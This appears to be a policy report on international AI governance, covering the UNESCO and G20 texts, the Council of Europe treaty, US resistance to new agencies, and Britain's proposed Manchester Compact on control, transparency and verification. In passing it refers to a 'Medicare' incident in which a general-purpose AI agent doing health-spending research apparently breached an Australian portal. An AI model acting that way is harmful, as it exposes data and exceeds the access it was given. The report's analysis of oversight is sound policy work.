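Bias and rights are the subject of the most international texts. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the G20 committed itself to AI principles in 2019, but neither text is binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, has gone further with a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it on the day it opened in September 2024, but it binds only those that ratify it. The treaty covers discrimination, but it has no inspectors, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A biased system that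 a government uses for border intelligence could therefore be exempt from the treaty and go unexamined by an institute that no longer looks for bias.

A new international AI agency would probably be the wrong place to test models for bias. Governments that could agree on how to contain an AI agent would soon disagree over what counts as discrimination or acceptable speech, and that dispute could delay the agency's other work. The drawback of leaving bias testing out is that nobody with access to unreleased models would be responsible for it.

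Many specialised bodies already deal with ordinary accidents. If an AI system in an aircraft fails, national aviation regulators investigate, and a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets the common standards. Medicines and medical devices also have regulators. But none of these bodies is responsible for a general-purpose agent that moves from one kind of system to another. The Medicare agent was doing research on health spending, and no health regulator would have thought of supervising it. An AI safety agency could fill this gap, provided that its founders did not limit it to deliberate attacks.

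The EU has gone furthest on binding standards with its AI Act. Many companies may find it simpler to follow the European rules everywhere. But the law protects people in the EU, and a company can still choose not to offer a product there. In Britain and the United States, the Network's recommendations are still only advice.

### American opposition to new institutions

An agency that set rules would conflict with the American centre's duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The wording leaves a little room for such an agency, because it refers to regulation by foreign governments, and an agency that the United States had joined would not be one. American officials could also decide that a particular rule was necessary. But the centre is also supposed to secure American dominance of AI standards, and an agency in which every member had a vote would be poorly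 suited to that.

The White House made its position plainer in September 2026, when it used its presidency of the G20 to ask the other members not to create any new bodies to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Lutnick, who had renamed the American centre, hosted the meeting in North Carolina with Kratsios. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended in person. Stan points out that Washington was trying to prevent the creation of bodies that could write rules, and was not proposing any rules itself.

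Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. The G20 members then agreed on principles for emerging technologies, meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Britain will therefore take over the G20 presidency just after the group endorsed a text with American priorities.

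Even a sympathetic president would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate for a treaty. A president can make less formal agreements alone, but a successor can drop them just as easily.

Trump did agree to the incident channel with China, however, so the American refusal is not complete. His administration seems willing to exchange warnings with a rival, which takes away little of its control, but not to let an international body decide what American companies may build. Incident notification is therefore the most promising function to start with, and a general power to set rules is the least promising.

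### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He announced it on 30 November 2026, on the strength of the warning from his AI Security Institute. In Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the government gives four aims:

- *Control*: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
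- *Transparency*: developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- *Independent verification*: outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- *Shared benefits*: AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three correspond closely to standards, notification and verification, so the compact covers much of what researchers have wanted from an agency, but it does not propose creating one. The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent staff and cannot compel its members, although, as Stan notes, national governments often cite its language when they act at home.

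The Medicare case supports transparency more directly than the other aims. If OpenAI had reported quickly, Australia could have closed the hole in its portal weeks earlier. But the announcement does not specify who would receive the reports, how soon, or whether a government would have to pass them on to the country affected. These details would determine whether the compact worked like the 1986 convention or merely encouraged companies to be more open.

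Verification is the most ambitious aim. Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript Byrne published. If the experts worked for the British institute, American companies and probably the White House would have to agree to admit them. If they worked for the companies, few people would regard them as independent. An international agency could offer inspectors from several countries, which is one of the better arguments for having one. Byrne also raised the problem that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Inspectors would give other governments little assurance if they could not report what they found.

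The fourth aim may be hard to agree on. Burnham explained it partly as concentrating powerful models in the hands of "good actors". Many governments would accept this as a way to keep the models from terrorists, but countries that already complain about their lack of access to AI will want to know who decides which actors are good. Ho and colleagues' proposed organisation to supply AI to poorer countries went further towards sharing the benefits. Tackling bias and discrimination is not among the four aims.

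Burnham also offered other countries the help of the British institute. This could be more useful than a communiqué to a government with no testers of its own. The institute would then be something like a substitute for an international agency, but it would still answer to British ministers and depend on American companies for access to the models it tests.

Britain intends to seek this international agreement before it passes any dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Narayan gave one reason in October, when he said that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island". The order is still awkward, because a promise to notify other countries depends on a domestic law that makes companies report. British diplomats will be asking other countries for something that Britain itself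 does not yet require of developers.

Writing for Chatham House in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs American and Chinese support. That condition is hard to meet, because Washington opposes new institutions and Beijing prefers the UN. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

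Britain could go ahead with whichever countries were willing. They could agree to warn one another and name contact points, which would better prepare them for the next breach. But the companies most likely to cause it are American or Chinese, and the agreement would not bind the governments that could make those companies report. A short notification agreement that included the United States and China would be worth more than a longer one without them, and it would build on a channel that both have already accepted.

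The G20's leaders are not due to meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and The Straits Times reported that Burnham has acknowledged the world cannot wait that long. Governments agreed on the 1986 convention in five months, but they were reacting to the Chernobyl disaster, which had spread radiation across Europe. The Medicare breach exposed some statistics that the Australian government later published anyway.
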